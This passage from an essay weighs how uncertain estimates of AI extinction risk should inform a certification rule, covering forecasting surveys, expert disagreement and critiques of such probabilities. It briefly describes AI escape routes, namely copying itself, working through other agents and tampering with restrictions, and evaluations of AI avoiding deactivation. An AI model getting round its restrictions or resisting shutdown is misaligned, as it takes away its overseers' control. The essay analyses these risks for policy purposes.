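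A smaller case shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose a catastrophe needs two premises to be true, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Of the four equally likely combinations, one gives a product of 0.01, two give 0.09 and one gives 0.81. The average product is 0.25, which is also the product of the average probabilities, but three of the four products are below 0.1. A high probability for one premise can't make up for a low probability for the other, because no probability can exceed 1.

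The table shows the same gap in three sets of results. The second row uses each respondent's own six answers without mixing them. The average in the third row is an estimate from the smooth curve described above.

| Results | Typical | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Survey, each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| MTAIR's simulated reviewers | below 1% | about 5% |

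In every row, the typical result is below the breaking point of 2.9% and the average is above it. The government would therefore reject the certification rule if it used the typical result and adopt it if it used the average.

The government should decide by expected net benefit, even if that means adopting a rule that is probably a mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1%, which gives the rule a net benefit of −0.0065, and a 10% chance that the risk is 50%, which gives a net benefit of 0.165. The expected net benefit is about 0.011, so the government should adopt the rule. The mean risk of 5.9% gives the same answer because, with the other base values, the net benefit is 0.35P − 0.01, which is linear in the risk P. The government would wrongly reject the rule if it used the median risk of 1%.

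The mean is not enough when certificates work worst in the worlds where the risk is highest, as in the earlier example of fast and slow progress. The government then has to calculate the net benefit in each world and average the results.

The essay's author accepts that people can argue about which average to use, but he thinks any single number is misleading. He suggests that in a high-risk world we might give up much of AI's economic benefit to stay safe, while in a low-risk world we might treat AI roughly as we treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. A plan for the average risk might suit neither world.

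He compares this to buying a house in an area where the annual risk of fire is 10%. The buyer then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those have a 50% risk, and the rest have a 1% risk. The owner of a dangerous house should sell it or replace the wiring, while the owner of a safe one needs to do very little, so the buyer has good reason to find out who did the wiring. Until then, 10% is still the right figure for deciding how much to pay for insurance.

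Other readers doubted that the survey describes different worlds at all. The spread of answers shows how much 42 people disagree, not how likely the world is to be safe or dangerous. For example, one person might be sure that the risk is 50%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Both would answer 50%, so nobody could tell from the survey which view each person held.

Mixing respondents' answers can also change the average. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six premises and another gives 99%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks the answer for each premise at random from the two respondents, the average falls to 2.6%, just below the breaking point. In the actual survey, mixing lowered the average less, from 17.3% to 9.7%.

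The gap between typical and average results also depends on how the modeller frames the question. In a model like the one Nate Soares prefers, where survival requires several things to go right, the same kind of uncertainty would make the typical risk higher than the average. Whom the modeller asks also matters, since using only the answers from self-described experts lowered the share of results below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%.

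### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

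The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

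The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

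The institute also asked which events before 2030 would bring the two groups closer. One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, such as avoiding deactivation when operating outside a controlled environment. For the median pair of participants, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

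In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, including the sceptics'. But it is only one question about what AI can do, and someone can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will kill everyone. The institute leaves open how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

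The two medians, 0.12% and 20%, lie on either side of 2.9%. They aren't perfect substitutes for P, because the institute counted only extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, while Carlsmith also counted humanity's loss of control. The sceptics would probably give a higher figure under his definition. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low human well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

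A government that can't tell which group is right can still decide by taking a weighted average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%. The average is above the breaking point if the concerned group's estimate gets more than about 14% of the weight. The government could therefore think the sceptics are probably right and still adopt the rule.

### Two readers of one text

People also disagree about the numbers when they are only reporting what someone else has written. To check his software against human readers, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to turn a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen into a Bayesian network. The paper describes how current and near-term AI could add to existential risks, for example by fuelling arms races or distorting political decisions. According to *AMTAIR*, the two readers identified almost the same main causes and links,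 but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Meyer suggests that a statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

A difference of that size could easily reverse the certification decision. The breaking point for alignment difficulty is 0.22, so two readers who estimated alignment difficulty at 0.40 and 0.10 from the same text would reach opposite conclusions about the rule. An analyst who infers a probability from an author's prose should ask the author for a number, or at least test the whole range of plausible readings.

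The exercise used only two readers and one paper, so it can't show how common such differences are. The agreement about causes is also less reassuring than it looks, because any link missing from the paper would be missing from both networks.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe these estimates as speculation made respectable by numbers. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Forecasters can usually defend a probability with similar past events or a well-tested theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has neither, so the estimates are only personal judgements. The forecasters'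 skill is also hard to check, because a good record on common events is little evidence of skill at predicting rare ones.

Developing a theory that would produce better numbers may be very difficult, for reasons Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the claim that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, and ask what a formal model would need to contain to test one common argument for it.

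Their method is easiest to see in their example of a rocket. Suppose someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this argument, however accurate it is in other ways. The argument about AI similarly rules out many simple models. An informative one must meet these conditions:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" have to emerge from the details of the modelled world. A model that gives the AI two actions labelled "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying what people want.
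- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in that world.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around its restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

The modellers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. If they want a proof as well as experiments, experts must be able to work out the best strategy for each goal and show that it is close to optimal. Toy problems and some versions of poker are simple enough for that, but the real world isn't. Each condition complicates the model and makes such a proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. Experiments can't easily settle the question, because a direct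 test would risk causing extinction.

None of the policy models described so far comes close to meeting these conditions. In the certification example, P is just a number, and in Carlsmith's model "existential catastrophe" is just the last item on a list. We can use these models to work out what follows from an estimate of the risk, but not to test the estimate. That isn't a defect in a model designed to compare policies, but it means P has to come from judgement, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

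### When a comparison is enough

One reply is that the decision doesn't require an exact probability. Meyer argues in *Discussion*, the thesis chapter that answers objections to his software, that it is often enough to know whether a parameter is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. A researcher on the MTAIR project has similarly suggested that a risk assessment should start by setting decision thresholds, since most people in policy debates want to know the probability of doom only to judge how much to give up to reduce it.

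This reply works when every serious estimate is on the same side of the breaking point, which can happen if the policy's cost is very low or very high. With the other base values, the breaking point for P is the cost divided by 0.35. The certification rule would be justified even at the sceptics' 0.12% if it cost less than about 0.0004 on the scale used for c, and unjustified even at the concerned group's 20% if it cost more than 0.07. In both cases the government could ignore the dispute about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

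But the groups disagree about the rule at costs between those two, which differ by a factor of more than 160, and the base cost of 0.01 is in that range. Saying that P is above 2.9% is less demanding than saying that it is 5.1%, but it is still a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, so anyone who rejects all such claims has to reject it too. The opposite claim, that the risk is too low to justify the rule, is no easier to defend. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or harmful.

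The 2.9% breaking point also depends on the rule's other uncertain parameters. It rises to 6.8% if certificates remove 40% of the risk and 18% of development leaves, and falls to 1.9% if they remove 60% and 5% leaves. Someone who is sure the risk is about 5% therefore still can't say which side of the breaking point it is on without knowing how well the rule would work.

Even a reliable comparison may not settle a decision, because expected value also depends on the stakes on each side. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it brings deadly technologies sooner. It gives about a 3 in 4 chance that superforecasters, rather than domain experts, are right about extinction risk. Combining this with other judgements, it estimates about a 6% chance that we live in a world where faster science isn't worth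 the risk, though it calls this precision "a bit of a fiction".

Those odds favour faster science, but speeding it up would still be a mistake if the average loss in the bad 6% of cases were more than about 16 times the average gain in the rest. The same 3 in 4 trust in superforecasters would also not be enough to reject the certification rule. Weighting the sceptics' 0.12% by three quarters and the concerned group's 20% by one quarter gives an average risk of 5.1%, well above the breaking point.

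Parameters that describe more ordinary events are easier to compare with their breaking points. To decide whether the displaced share is above or below 0.20, a government could look at how many companies moved after earlier regulations, ask developers about their plans, or introduce the rule in stages and count how many leave. Developers might bluff about leaving, and AI companies might behave differently from banks or chemical firms. But the government could learn from past cases and correct its estimate within a few years, neither of which is possible for the probability of human extinction.
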